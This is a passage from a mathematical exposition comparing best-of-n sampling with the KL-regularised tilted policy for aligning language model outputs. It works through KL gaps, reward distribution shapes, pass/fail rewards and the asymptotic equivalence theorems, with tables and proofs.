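| Policy | Expected reward | KL from base | Penalised objective | KL gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
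| Best-of-2 | 2.144 | 0.180 | 2.054 | 0.251 |
| Best-of-3 | 2.333 | 0.413 | 2.127 | 0.106 |
| Best-of-4 | 2.453 | 0.607 | 2.150 | 0.059 |
| Best-of-5 | 2.536 | 0.766 | 2.153 | 0.052 |
| Best-of-6 | 2.597 | 0.897 | 2.148 | 0.063 |
| Tilted | 2.503 | 0.648 | 2.180 | 0 |

The tilted policy is 0.648 nats from the base, and $e^{0.648}\approx1.9$, so the first rule selects best-of-2. Best-of-4 comes closest to the tilted policy in divergence, and best-of-5 comes closest in reward. The gap for best-of-2 is more than four times as large as the gap for either of the others. Best-of-5 has the highest objective and the smallest gap, as the ranking result implies. Its objective is 0.026 below the optimum, which is $\beta$ times its gap of 0.052.

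Best-of-6 has a higher expected reward than the tilted policy. This is consistent with the tilted policy being optimal, because best-of-6 also has a larger KL divergence from the base policy. A plot of reward alone would make best-of-6 look like the better method.

### Estimating the gap from scored samples

A real prompt has too many possible responses to list, but we can compare the two policies using a sample of responses from the base policy. The comparison requires only the rewards of these responses, not a training run or token probabilities. We draw $N$ responses, with $N$ much larger than any $n$ of interest, and sort their rewards from lowest to highest, $r_1\le\dots\le r_N$.

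For best-of-n, give the $i$-th sample the weight

$$w_i=\left(\frac iN\right)^n-\left(\frac{i-1}N\right)^n,$$

which comes from its quantile in the pool. The weighted average $\sum_i w_ir_i$ estimates the expected reward. For long responses the divergence from the base needs no estimation, because $\log n-(n-1)/n$ is accurate.

For the tilted policy, use normalised exponential weights:

$$\lambda_i=\frac{e^{r_i/\beta}}{\sum_{j=1}^N e^{r_j/\beta}}.$$

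(Subtracting the largest reward from all of them first leaves the weights unchanged and prevents numerical overflow.) The sum $\sum_i\lambda_ir_i$ estimates the expected reward, and the divergence from the base is approximately

$$\widehat\Delta=\sum_{i=1}^N\lambda_i\log(N\lambda_i).$$

This equals $\log N$ minus the entropy of the weights. It is zero when the weights are equal and nearly $\log N$ when a single weight dominates. Substituting the four estimates into the gap identity gives the gap. One can also compute the gap as $\sum_iw_i\log(w_i/\lambda_i)$, which treats the pool as the complete set of responses, as in the worked example.

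The samples don't depend on $n$ or $\beta$, so one pool is enough to test every combination of the two. *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) uses this approach with 8,192 scored responses per prompt to compare policy tilting with best-of-n.

### When a few samples carry most of the weight

Estimates from the exponential weights can be less reliable than those from the best-of-n weights. Under best-of-n, no sample can have a weight above about $n/N$, so with 8,192 samples and $n=64$ the top response has less than 1% of the total weight. The exponential weights have no such limit. If $\beta$ is small or a few rewards are far above the rest, a few samples can have nearly all the weight, and every estimate for the tilted policy then depends on which high-scoring responses happened to be in the pool.

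The usual measure of this is the effective sample size, $1/\sum_i\lambda_i^2$. It equals $N$ when all weights are the same and 1 when a single sample has all the weight. If the five responses in the worked example were a random sample from a larger set, the effective sample size would be only 1.9, and the estimates for the tilted policy would be very unreliable. For large pools the effective sample size is about $N/(1+\chi^2)$, where $\chi^2$ is the chi-squared divergence of the tilted policy from the base. This divergence gives more weight than KL to large probability ratios. *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (2025) uses it to measure how well the base policy covers the responses that the tilted policy favours.

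The estimate $\widehat\Delta$ also cannot exceed $\log N$, which is 9.0 nats for a pool of 8,192, so if it comes close to that limit, the true divergence could be much larger. *Universal Bounds for Self-Normalized Kullback-Leibler Estimation* (Phan, Mackey and Alvarez-Melis, 2026) proves that the estimate exceeds the true divergence by less than $\log2\approx0.69$ nats on average, whatever the pool size, and its numerical search suggests that the worst case is nearer 0.15. There is no similar limit on how far the estimate can fall below the true divergence. The paper also cites a result by Chatterjee and Diaconis that this kind of weighting needs roughly $e^{\Delta}$ samples to work. A tilted policy 3 nats from the base therefore needs a pool well above 20, and one at 10 nats needs a pool well above 22,000.

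Uneven weights are a reason to distrust the estimates, but the estimates can also be wrong when the weights are equal. In the earlier example of a one-in-a-million response with a reward of $20\beta$, the tilted policy almost always returns that response and is 13.8 nats from the base. But more than 99% of pools of 8,192 samples don't contain it. In those pools every reward is 0, so all the weights are equal, $\widehat\Delta$ is zero and the effective sample size is 8,192, the maximum. Comparing the estimates from half the pool and the full pool can reveal a heavy upper tail, but it can't detect a high-reward response that is missing from the pool.

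Estimation error usually makes best-of-n look closer to the tilted policy than it is. The only difficult term in the formula for the gap is $\log Z$, and because of Jensen's inequality, its natural estimate, the log of the pool's average $e^{r_i/\beta}$, is too low on average. But $\log Z$ is the same for every $n$, so it drops out when comparing two values of $n$ at the same $\beta$. A user with an unreliable estimate of the gap can still find the best $n$ by maximising the penalised objective.

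### Mroueh's bound for finite n

Mroueh gives an explicit upper bound on the gap in Proposition 2 of the 2024 paper. If all rewards lie between $-M$ and $M$, and $n=e^\Delta$, then

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi_n\,\|\,\pi_\beta)\le\frac{\sqrt{2\pi}\,M\,\big(e^{2M/\beta}-1\big)}{\beta}\,e^{-\Delta/2}.$$

Mroueh presents the bound as a finite-$n$ counterpart of the result by Yang and colleagues, and describes that result as showing that the gap goes to zero as $n$ goes to infinity. The factor $e^{-\Delta/2}=1/\sqrt n$ decreases with $n$, but this alone does not show that the bound does, because for a given prompt and reward, a larger $\Delta$ means a smaller $\beta$, and $\beta$ appears inside an exponential.

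In fact the bound always grows. The tilted policy's log ratio to the base is never more than $2M/\beta$, so $\Delta\le2M/\beta$, and therefore $e^{2M/\beta}\ge e^\Delta=n$. Substituting this shows that the bound is at least

$$\frac{2M}{\beta}\times1.25\,\frac{n-1}{\sqrt n}.$$

Two expected rewards can differ by at most $2M$, so by Lemma 2 the gap is at most $2M/\beta$, which is the first factor in the proposition's bound. For $n \ge 3$, the second factor is greater than 1, so the proposition is true but weaker than this trivial bound.

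The gap could go to zero even if the bound on it is weak. The following calculation, which isn't from any of the papers discussed here, tests this by assuming that the rewards of base-policy responses are uniform between 0 and 1. The expected reward of best-of-n is $n/(n+1)$, which is $1/(n+1)$ below the maximum. The tilted policy has density proportional to $e^{u/\beta}$ at reward $u$. For small $\beta$, its expected reward is close to $1-\beta$, and its KL divergence from the base policy is close to $\log(1/\beta)-1$.

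Setting $n=e^\Delta$ then gives $n\approx1/(e\beta)$. Best-of-n falls short of the maximum by about $e\beta$ and the tilted policy by about $\beta$, so the difference in reward divided by $\beta$ tends to $e-1$. The unspent part of the budget tends to 1 nat. By the gap identity,

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi_n\,\|\,\pi_\beta)\;\to\;(e-1)-1=e-2\approx0.72.$$

The gap does not go to zero. If we equate the two divergences instead, then $n\approx1/\beta$, both policies fall short of the maximum by almost the same amount, and the gap goes to zero. The table gives the values for several $n$, with the corresponding $\beta$ under each rule.

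| $n$ | $\beta$ for $n=e^\Delta$ | Gap | $\beta$ for equal KL | Gap | $\beta$ for equal reward | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.0920 | 0.424 | 0.203 | 0.020 | 0.208 | 0.019 |
| 16 | 0.0230 | 0.621 | 0.0587 | 0.002 | 0.0588 | 0.002 |
| 64 | 0.0057 | 0.692 | 0.0154 | 0.0001 | 0.0154 | 0.0001 |

For $n=4$, shifting the rewards to lie between −0.5 and 0.5 makes $M=0.5$. Mroueh's bound is then about 360,000 nats, while the true gap is 0.42 nats. For $n=16$, the bound is about $10^{20}$ nats.

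The bound is so loose because of how it is proved. The proof bounds the reward shortfall by how much the average of $n$ exponential weights differs from $Z$, then applies a standard inequality for averages of bounded quantities. Such averages only begin to stabilize at about $e^\Delta$ draws, so there is no reason to expect the average to be close to $Z$ at $n=e^\Delta$.

The uniform example also shows that a policy can be nearly optimal in reward and still differ from the tilted policy. At $n=64$ under the first rule, the expected rewards differ by less than 0.01, and best-of-n loses only 0.004 of the penalised objective. These differences are negligible for someone who cares about average reward, but the gap stays near 0.7 nats because it equals the loss in the objective divided by $\beta$, which is very small here. The example doesn't contradict the theorem of Yang and colleagues, which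 concerns responses of growing length rather than a larger $n$ for a fixed distribution of rewards.

Mroueh and Apoorva Nitsure published a later version of the paper in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* in 2025 and presented it as a poster at ICLR in 2026. Its abstract mentions no correction and, like the original abstract, does not mention the proposition. Whether the 2024 bound is evidence that best-of-n converges to the tilted policy depends on which matching rule the claim assumes.

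## Checking whether the reward distribution makes the two policies agree

The gap computed from a pool of scored responses is 0.02 nats on one prompt and 0.7 on another. The difference comes from the shape of the reward distribution, which is how often the base policy produces each level of reward. Best-of-n uses only the ranking of the responses, while the tilted policy also uses the distances between their rewards. The two policies agree when those distances follow one particular pattern along the ranking.

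In the comparisons below, we choose $\beta$ so that both policies have the same KL divergence from the base policy. Doubling every reward then only doubles the matching $\beta$, so the gap between the policies depends on $n$ and the shape of the reward distribution, but not on the units of the reward.

### The exact condition

Balasundaram and Rameshwar proved in October 2026 which shape makes the gap zero when rewards have no ties. Their Theorem II.6 covers every $n\ge2$. Let $G(l)$ be the fraction of base-policy responses with reward at most $l$. In the notation used here, where $\beta$ is the inverse of theirs, the two policies coincide if and only if there is a ceiling $b$ such that

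$$G(l)=\exp\!\left(\frac{l-b}{\beta(n-1)}\right)\quad\text{for } l\le b.$$

In other words, the distance $b-r(y)$ of a response's reward below the ceiling follows an exponential distribution with mean $\beta(n-1)$.

The proof is short. Best-of-n multiplies the base probability of a response with reward $l$ by $n\,G(l)^{n-1}$, and the tilted policy multiplies it by $e^{l/\beta}/Z$. If the policies coincide, these factors are equal:

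$$n\,G(l)^{n-1}=\frac{e^{l/\beta}}{Z}.$$

Solving for $G(l)$ gives the formula in the theorem, with $b=\beta\log(nZ)$. Since $G$ is a cumulative distribution without jumps, it has to rise to 1, which it does at $l=b$, so no response scores above $b$. For the other direction, suppose that $G$ has this form. Then $n\,G(l)^{n-1}=n\,e^{(l-b)/\beta}$, which is proportional to $e^{l/\beta}$, so best-of-n is the tilted policy. The two KL divergences then match automatically at $\log n-(n-1)/n$. (The published proof has a plus sign in place of the minus in this last formula, but the slip doesn't affect the result.)

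Best-of-n is the tilted policy for the reward $\log F$, by the log-quantile identity. The theorem is the converse of that identity. If best-of-n is the tilted policy for a reward without ties, then that reward is $\log F$ up to a constant and a change of units.

If the average distance below the ceiling is $s$, the median response is $0.69s$ below the ceiling, the best 1% are within $0.01s$ of it, and the worst 1% are more than $4.6s$ below it. On such a task, most responses are nearly as good as possible and a few are very bad. The matching penalty is $\beta=s/(n-1)$, so a distribution that satisfies the condition for one $n$ satisfies it for every $n$.

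The condition also requires rewards that extend down to minus infinity, so a reward with a lower limit can't satisfy it exactly. Best-of-n almost never returns the lowest-reward responses, which limits the effect of this mismatch.

Real responses are discrete, and Balasundaram and Rameshwar also measured how much that disturbs the match. They took $d$ equally likely outcomes, numbered $i=1,\dots,d$, and gave outcome $i$ the reward $b+\beta(n-1)\log(i/d)$, which satisfies the condition in the limit of large $d$. Theorem II.7 states that for $n\ge4$

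$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi_n\,\|\,\pi_\beta)=\frac{n}{8(n-2)}\cdot\frac1{d^2}+O\!\left(\frac1{d^3}\right).$$

For $n=4$ the leading term is $0.25/d^2$. With ten outcomes that is 0.0025 nats, and the exact gap is 0.0018. With a thousand outcomes it is below one millionth of a nat. So if the base policy spreads its probability over many long responses, a substantial gap must come from the shape of the reward distribution rather than from discreteness. The theorem assumes equally likely outcomes, so it doesn't cover prompts where one short answer has most of the probability.

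### Uniform, normal and exponential rewards

The gap identity also gives the gap for other common shapes of the reward distribution, which none of the papers discussed here reports. At equal KL, the gap is the difference in expected reward divided by $\beta$. The table lists the gap in nats.

| Rewards under the base policy | $n=4$ | $n=16$ | $n=64$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential below a ceiling | 0 | 0 | 0 |
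| Uniform | 0.020 | 0.002 | 0.0001 |
| Normal | 0.11 | 0.29 | 0.44 |
| Exponential above a floor | 0.31 | 0.70 | 1.01 |

Uniform rewards don't satisfy the condition, but the gap between the two policies is small and shrinks quickly as $n$ grows. For large $n$, the winner almost always comes from the top of the distribution, where $\log u$ is close to $u-1$. There, a reward equal to the quantile and a reward equal to its logarithm differ by almost exactly a constant. The same argument applies to any reward that has a maximum and a finite, nonzero density there. If the density instead falls linearly to zero at the maximum, the gap settles at about 0.07 nats as $n$ grows, which is still small.

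For uniform rewards, a small change to best-of-n also brings it close to the tilted policy. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) analyses Best-of-Poisson, which draws the number of candidates from a Poisson distribution instead of fixing it, and finds that its KL divergence is almost the same as the tilted policy's at equal expected reward. Best-of-n has a density proportional to a power of the quantile $u$, and averaging these powers with Poisson weights produces a factor of the form $e^{\mu u}$. The tilted policy has the same exponential factor when rewards are uniform.

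Normally distributed rewards have no maximum, and the gap between the two policies grows with $n$. If the rewards have mean 0 and standard deviation 1, tilting shifts the bell curve up by $1/\beta$ without changing its width, so the tilted policy's expected reward is $1/\beta$. Its divergence from the base policy is $1/(2\beta^2)$. Best-of-16 has a divergence of 1.835 nats, which the tilted policy matches when $1/\beta$ is 1.92. The expected reward of best-of-16 is the average maximum of 16 normal draws, 1.77. The gap is $1/\beta$ times the difference in expected reward, or $1.92\times0.15\approx0.29$.

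The two policies differ at both ends of the ranking. The tilted policy multiplies the probability of a response three standard deviations above the mean by 50, whereas best-of-16 can't multiply any probability by more than 16. A response with exactly average reward keeps 16% of its base probability under the tilted policy and only 0.05% under best-of-16. Best-of-n therefore concentrates on a narrower range of rewards, with a standard deviation of 0.54 for $n=16$ against 1 for the tilted policy. The gap between the policies widens slowly as $n$ increases, growing like $\tfrac12\log\log n$ for large $n$ and reaching only 0.67 nats at $n=1000$.

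The normal case may be the most relevant one in the table. Aouad and colleagues model choosing a response as choosing among independent normal rewards, and they show that $K$ nats of divergence can raise the expected reward by at most $\sigma\sqrt{2K}$, where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation. Under normal rewards, the tilted policy reaches this bound and best-of-16 reaches 92% of it.

Aouad and colleagues used a 70-billion-parameter reward model in place of human judgement to label the training data for smaller reward models. They then examined how the best achievable score from the large model rises with the number of labelled comparisons, $M$. A curve in $\sqrt{\log M}$ fitted almost equally well for best-of-n and tilting. With the smallest reward model and noise-free labels, $R^2$ was 0.992 for best-of-n and 0.991 for tilting. This supports using one method in place of the other when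 estimating how quality scales with data. It is weak evidence about the gap between the two policies, since they can have similar average rewards and still tend to produce different responses.

The last row of the table reverses the exact condition, so that most responses score near a floor and a few score far above it. Suppose the rewards are exponential with mean 1. The tilted policy's rewards are then exponential too, with mean $\beta/(\beta-1)$. Matching the divergence of best-of-16 requires $\beta=1.30$, which gives an expected reward of 4.29, while best-of-16 averages 3.38. Dividing the difference by $\beta$ gives 0.70 nats. Unlike in the other rows, the tilted policy's expected reward becomes infinite as $\beta$ falls towards 1, and no tilted policy exists at $\beta\le1$.

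### Heavy upper tails

A reward distribution has a heavy upper tail if the probability of a reward above $t$ falls more slowly than any exponential in $t$. Then $Z$, the average of $e^{r/\beta}$, is infinite for every $\beta$, so the tilted policy doesn't exist. Proofs about the tilted policy therefore need an assumption that excludes this case. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* assumes that the reward has an upper bound, *Power Distribution Bridges Sampling, Self-Reward RL, and Self-Distillation* assumes that $Z$ is finite, and Dandapanthula and colleagues assume finitely many possible responses.

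Limiting the KL divergence doesn't solve the problem, because with a heavy-tailed reward some policies have arbitrarily high expected reward within any KL budget, however small. This result is from Kwa and colleagues (2024), and *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) repeats it.

Suppose, for example, that a base-policy response scores above $T$ with probability $e^{-\sqrt T}$, which makes the average reward 2. Another policy samples only from the responses that score above $T$ with probability $p$, and otherwise samples from the base policy. Its KL divergence from the base policy is at most $p\sqrt T$, and it raises the expected reward by about $pT$ or more. With $T=10{,}000$ and $p=0.001$, the expected reward rises by at least 10 points and the KL divergence is at most 0.1 nats. With $T=1{,}000{,}000$ and $p=0.0001$,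 the expected reward rises by about 100 points under the same KL bound. Raising $T$ further, while lowering $p$ to keep $p\sqrt T$ at 0.1, increases the gain without limit, so the budgeted objective has no maximum.

Best-of-n is still well defined here, because it only compares $n$ rewards and can't raise the probability of any response by more than a factor of $n$. In the same example, best-of-16 has an expected reward of 13.0. Zhang and colleagues prove that when the tail falls like $e^{-t^\theta}$, the reward gain of best-of-n grows no faster than about $(\log n)^{1/\theta}$, which is $(\log n)^2$ in this example, where $\theta=1/2$. So if the tail is heavy, best-of-n can't approximate the KL-optimal policy, because that policy doesn't exist.

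Real systems usually limit response length, which makes the number of possible responses, and therefore $Z$, finite. A tilted policy then exists, but a few extreme responses can determine it, which makes estimates from a pool of samples unreliable.

Zhang and colleagues report that rewards from common open-source reward models often look roughly light-tailed on ordinary prompts, and that they had to construct heavy-tailed rewards for some of their experiments. In practice, heavy-tailed errors in the reward model matter more.

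### Reading the shape from a pool

The two policies agree exactly when the reward is a linear function of its log quantile, with slope $\beta(n-1)$. If rewards rarely tie, a user can check this by sorting a pool of $N$ rewards, plotting the $i$-th lowest against $\log(i/N)$, and seeing whether the points near the top lie on a line. If they do, best-of-n is close to a tilted policy, and the slope divided by $n-1$ gives its $\beta$. If the curve bends upwards at the right-hand end, the best responses are further ahead of the rest than best-of-n can take into account.

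Only the part of the plot that best-of-n uses matters. The winner's log quantile is $-1/n$ on average, so for $n=16$ it makes sense to compare rewards at log quantiles of $-2.5/16$, $-1.5/16$ and $-0.5/16$, which are the 85.5th, 91.1st and 96.9th percentiles. If the plot is straight, the reward increases by the same amount between each point and the next. The ratio of the upper increase to the lower one is 1.06 for uniform rewards, 1.85 for normal rewards and 2.2 for rewards exponential above a floor. The three shapes rank in the same order by this ratio as by their gaps. Like the estimates of the gap, the check can't detect an extreme response that is missing from the pool.

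### Pass/fail rewards

Many tasks in mathematics and programming use a checker that gives a reward of 1 to a correct answer and 0 to a wrong one. With such rewards, the two policies coincide for a suitable $\beta$, provided that best-of-n breaks ties at random. Both policies keep the base policy's relative probabilities among the correct answers and among the wrong ones, so they can differ only in the total probability of a correct answer, and adjusting $\beta$ can remove that difference.

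Let $p$ be the base policy's success rate on a prompt. Best-of-n fails only if all $n$ draws are wrong, so its success rate is $1-(1-p)^n$. The tilted policy multiplies the odds of success by $e^{1/\beta}$. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* gives the value of $1/\beta$ for any target success rate $\mu$:

$$\frac1\beta=\log\frac{\mu}{1-\mu}+\log\frac{1-p}{p}.$$

Substituting the success rate of best-of-n for $\mu$ gives

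$$\frac1\beta=\log\frac{1-(1-p)^n}{p\,(1-p)^{n-1}}.$$

The answer depends on $p$, so a fixed $n$ corresponds to a different penalty on each prompt. The table shows this for $n=4$.

| Base success rate | Best-of-4 success rate | $1/\beta$ | $\beta$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.039 | 1.40 | 0.71 |
| 0.2 | 0.590 | 1.75 | 0.57 |
| 0.5 | 0.938 | 2.71 | 0.37 |
| 0.8 | 0.998 | 5.05 | 0.20 |

On very hard prompts $1/\beta$ approaches $\log n$, which is 1.39 for $n=4$, and on very easy ones it grows without limit. Best-of-n therefore corresponds to a smaller $\beta$, and so to stronger optimisation, on easier prompts. A model trained with one $\beta$ for all prompts has a different target. At $1/\beta=2.2$, for example, the tilted policy succeeds 69% of the time on the prompt with a base rate of 0.2 and 90% of the time on the one with a base rate of 0.5, compared with 59% and 94% for best-of-4.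 The two methods agree on each prompt if $\beta$ is chosen separately for it, but no single pair of $n$ and $\beta$ makes them agree on both.

The same dependence makes $\beta$ hard to interpret. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* calculates that a success rate of 90% requires $\beta=0.23$ if the base rate is 0.1 and $\beta=0.45$ if it is 0.5. Best-of-n needs about 22 draws at a base rate of 0.1 and 4 at 0.5. The paper recommends specifying the target success rate instead of $\beta$.

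For pass/fail rewards, best-of-n can also match the tilted policy more closely than a trained model does. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* illustrates this with a toy model that writes three-token sequences, where 9 of the 27 possible sequences are correct. The base model succeeds about 35% of the time. The trained model chooses each token based only on the one before it, so it can't represent the tilted policy exactly. At $1/\beta=10$, training put 97% of the probability on a single correct sequence, although the tilted policy spreads its probability over all nine. Best-of-22 with random tie-breaking has almost the same $\beta$ on this task and keeps the nine sequences in their base-policy proportions.

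### Why ties change the condition

The agreement for pass/fail rewards doesn't contradict Theorem II.6, because the theorem assumes that two independent draws almost never have the same reward, and with a checker they often do. Balasundaram and Rameshwar conclude from the theorem that, for outputs of length one, the gap is zero only in the continuous case. That is too broad, because the theorem's assumption excludes every discrete distribution.

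A condition that covers discrete rewards follows from the exact form of best-of-n. With random tie-breaking, best-of-n multiplies the base probability of a response by

$$g(y)=\frac{F(y)^n-F^-(y)^n}{F(y)-F^-(y)},$$

where $F^-(y)$ is the fraction of base-policy responses that score strictly lower. The policies coincide if and only if $r(y)/\beta-\log g(y)$ has the same value for every response. In other words, each step in reward from one level to the next, divided by $\beta$, has to equal the corresponding step in $\log g$. Two reward levels have only one step between them, and one choice of $\beta$ always matches it. Three levels have two steps, and a single $\beta$ can match both only if they are in the right proportion.

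### The three-response example

The earlier example had a poor, a fair and a good response with base probabilities 0.75, 0.20 and 0.05. *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025), the source of the example, gives them rewards of 0.016, 0.164 and 0.820. The sizes of these rewards don't affect the best-of-4 probabilities, but they do affect the tilted policy. Best-of-4 has a true divergence of 0.425 nats from the base policy, and the tilted policy has the same divergence at $\beta\approx0.34$.

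| Response | Reward | Base policy | Best-of-4 | Tilted policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poor | 0.016 | 0.750 | 0.316 | 0.466 |
| Fair | 0.164 | 0.200 | 0.498 | 0.193 |
| Good | 0.820 | 0.050 | 0.185 | 0.340 |
| Expected reward | | 0.086 | 0.239 | 0.318 |

At the same distance from the base policy, the tilted policy returns the good response almost twice as often as best-of-4, and its average reward is a third higher. The gap is 0.24 nats. Most of best-of-4's divergence comes from replacing the poor response with the fair one, which adds little reward. The tilted policy makes the fair response slightly less likely than the base policy does and moves probability to the good one.

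The steps in $\log g$ explain the difference. For best-of-4, the step from poor to fair is 1.78 and the step from fair to good is 0.40, so the first is about 4.5 times the second. In the actual rewards, these steps are 0.148 and 0.656, so the second is about 4.4 times the first. Best-of-4 therefore behaves as though the good response were barely better than the fair one.

*Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* plots expected reward against KL divergence for this example and finds that best-of-n stays visibly below the optimal curve until $n$ is about 50. By then the draws include the good response 92% of the time, so both policies almost always return it. At equal divergence, the expected reward is 0.770 for best-of-n and 0.778 for the optimal policy, and the gap has fallen to about 0.06 nats. The agreement at large $n$ depends on there being a single best response that the base policy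 produces fairly often.

### The simulation by Yang and colleagues

The most favourable numbers for best-of-n come from a simulation that Yang and colleagues describe in the closing remarks of their 2024 paper. They generated a random base policy $p$ over $K$ outcomes and a second random distribution $q$, used $\log q$ as the reward, and compared best-of-n with the tilted policy at equal KL divergence. With more than 1,000 outcomes, the gap was below 0.01 nats for every $n$ from 1 to 1,000. With fewer than ten outcomes, it was below 0.5 nats. They call the first result striking and leave the explanation to future research.

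Yang and colleagues describe $p$ and $q$ only as random, but how they generated $q$ determines the shape of the reward distribution. One possible explanation, which they do not state, is that they drew a uniform number $U_i$ between 0 and 1 for each outcome and divided by the total to make the probabilities sum to one. The reward of outcome $i$ would then be $\log U_i$ minus a constant. The probability that $-\log U_i$ exceeds $x$ is the probability that $U_i$ is below $e^{-x}$, which is $e^{-x}$. The distance below the ceiling would therefore follow an exponential distribution, as Theorem II.6 requires, and the gap would be zero apart from the effects of having finitely many outcomes.

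Two other common ways of generating a random distribution don't fit the result, because their gaps at $n=4$ are well above 0.01 nats. Normalising exponential draws instead of uniform ones makes every distribution over the outcomes equally likely and gives a gap of about 0.045 nats, however many outcomes there are. Exponentiating normal draws and then normalising them gives normal rewards and a gap of 0.11 nats.

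But uniform draws don't fit the whole reported range either. Because the base probabilities are also random, the quantile of an outcome differs slightly from $U_i$, and best-of-n magnifies the error by raising the quantile to the power $n-1$. By a rough calculation, the average gap is about $n/(6K)$ when $n$ is well below $K$. With 1,000 outcomes, that is 0.017 nats at $n=100$. Keeping the gap below 0.01 up to $n=1000$ would take about 17,000 outcomes. So either the simulation used far more than 1,000 outcomes, or Yang and colleagues generated the distributions in some other way. Without knowing which, a user can't assume that the 0.01 figure carries over to a trained reward model, whose scores may be distributed very differently.

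## What the equivalence theorems prove about long responses

Yang and colleagues mention that simulation only in passing. Their main result is a theorem about longer and longer responses, with the number of draws growing exponentially in response length. Claims that best-of-n is equivalent to KL-regularised RL often rest on this theorem. *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment*, for example, cites it as showing that the two are asymptotically equivalent. The theorem is correct, but it concerns the KL gap divided by response length, and the undivided gap behaves differently.

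### Independent tokens and additive rewards

In the theorem, every response has exactly $m$ tokens, and the base policy draws each token independently from the same distribution $p$ over a finite vocabulary. The reward of a response is the sum of its tokens' rewards. Yang and colleagues also require that every token has positive probability and that no two tokens share a probability or a reward. The budget is $\delta$ nats per token, or $\Delta=m\delta$ for the whole response, so the number of draws is $n=e^\Delta=e^{m\delta}$.

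The exponential of a sum is a product, so the tilted policy also draws its tokens independently:

$$\pi_\beta(y_1,\dots,y_m)=\prod_{i=1}^m\varphi(y_i),\qquad \varphi(a)=\frac{p(a)\,e^{r(a)/\beta}}{z},\qquad z=\sum_a p(a)\,e^{r(a)/\beta}.$$

The condition $\mathrm{KL}(\varphi\,\|\,p)=\delta$ determines $\beta$, which therefore stays the same as $m$ grows.

Yang and colleagues illustrate this with a vocabulary of three tokens and $\delta=0.11$. The table gives their rewards, shifted so that the lowest is zero, and the tilted probabilities from the formula with $\beta\approx1.41$.

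| Token | Reward | Base probability $p$ | Tilted probability $\varphi$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.79 | 0.20 | 0.39 |
| B | 0.69 | 0.50 | 0.45 |
| C | 0 | 0.30 | 0.16 |

Tilting raises the average reward per token from 0.705 to 1.007.

Best-of-n makes the tokens dependent. With the same three tokens, $m=2$ and $n=2$, each token of the winner is A with probability 0.334. If the tokens were independent, both would be A with probability 0.112, but best-of-2 returns AA only if at least one of the two draws is AA, which has probability $1-0.96^2=0.078$. A response with only one A often wins, so an A in one position makes an A in the other less likely. Best-of-n still gives every rearrangement of a response the same probability when it breaks ties at random.

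Tokens are independent under the tilted policy but not under best-of-n. The two still become similar in the per-token sense as responses get longer. The proof uses large deviation theory, which studies how quickly the probability of an unusual average falls as the number of terms grows.

### How likely unusual token frequencies are

The order of the tokens affects neither the probability nor the reward of a response, so we only need to know how often each token occurs. Let $\lambda(a)$ be the fraction of the $m$ tokens that are $a$. The base policy usually produces responses with $\lambda$ close to $p$, and we can find the probability of any other $\lambda$ by counting the responses that have it.

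A single response with frequencies $\lambda$ has base probability

$$\prod_a p(a)^{m\lambda(a)}=\exp\Big(m\sum_a\lambda(a)\log p(a)\Big).$$

The number of ways to order its tokens is about $\exp\big(-m\sum_a\lambda(a)\log\lambda(a)\big)$. Multiplying the two gives the probability that the base policy writes some response with these frequencies:

$$P(\text{frequencies}=\lambda)\approx e^{-m\,\mathrm{KL}(\lambda\|p)}.$$

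*Conditional Limit Theorems under Markov Conditioning* (Csiszár, Cover and Choi, 1987) uses this counting method and bounds its error. The true probability is at most $e^{-m\,\mathrm{KL}(\lambda\|p)}$ and at least that value divided by $(m+1)^K$, where $K$ is the vocabulary size. The factor $(m+1)^K$ grows only polynomially in $m$, so the exponential dominates for large $m$. In the example, the tilted frequencies 0.39, 0.45 and 0.16 have a divergence of 0.11 from $p$, so the exponential term is about 1 in 60,000 for 100 tokens and $e^{-110}$ for 1,000 tokens.

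There are also far fewer possible sets of frequencies than responses. With three tokens and $m=100$, there are about $5\times10^{47}$ responses but only 5,151 sets of frequencies. The probability that $\lambda$ falls in a given region is therefore dominated by the point in that region closest to $p$ in KL divergence (Sanov's theorem).

### Why the best draw has the tilted frequencies

With $n=e^{m\delta}$ draws, the expected number of draws with frequencies $\lambda$ is roughly

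$$e^{m\delta}\cdot e^{-m\,\mathrm{KL}(\lambda\|p)}=e^{m(\delta-\mathrm{KL}(\lambda\|p))}.$$

If $\mathrm{KL}(\lambda\,\|\,p)$ is above $\delta$, this number shrinks to zero as $m$ grows, and almost certainly no draw has these frequencies. If the divergence is below $\delta$, the number grows exponentially, and many draws have them. The draws therefore cover the frequencies within $\delta$ nats of $p$ and almost nothing outside that range.

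Best-of-n picks the draw with the highest reward, and the reward per token is $\sum_a\lambda(a)\,r(a)$. It therefore finds the token frequencies with the highest average reward among those within $\delta$ nats of $p$. This is the budgeted objective for a single token, and its unique solution is the tilted policy $\varphi$. So the selected draw's token frequencies converge to $\varphi$.

(One inequality in the published proof is wrong. It makes the chance that $n-1$ draws all score below a very high reward exponentially small, when this chance is close to one. The conclusion survives, because the base policy's own probability of producing such a reward is already small enough.)

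The rest is short. Since the reward per token depends only on the frequencies, the two policies have the same average reward per token in the limit. The divergence of best-of-n from the base policy is at most $\log n=m\delta$, by the bound of Beirami and colleagues, so it stays within the budget. Lemma 2 then bounds the gap by the shortfall in total reward divided by $\beta$. Dividing by $m$ gives Theorem 2 of Yang and colleagues:

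$$\lim_{m\to\infty}\frac1m\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_n\,\|\,\pi_\beta)=0.$$

In the three-token example, the base policy's gap to the tilted policy is 0.10 nats per token however long the response is, so this result doesn't follow simply from dividing by a large number.

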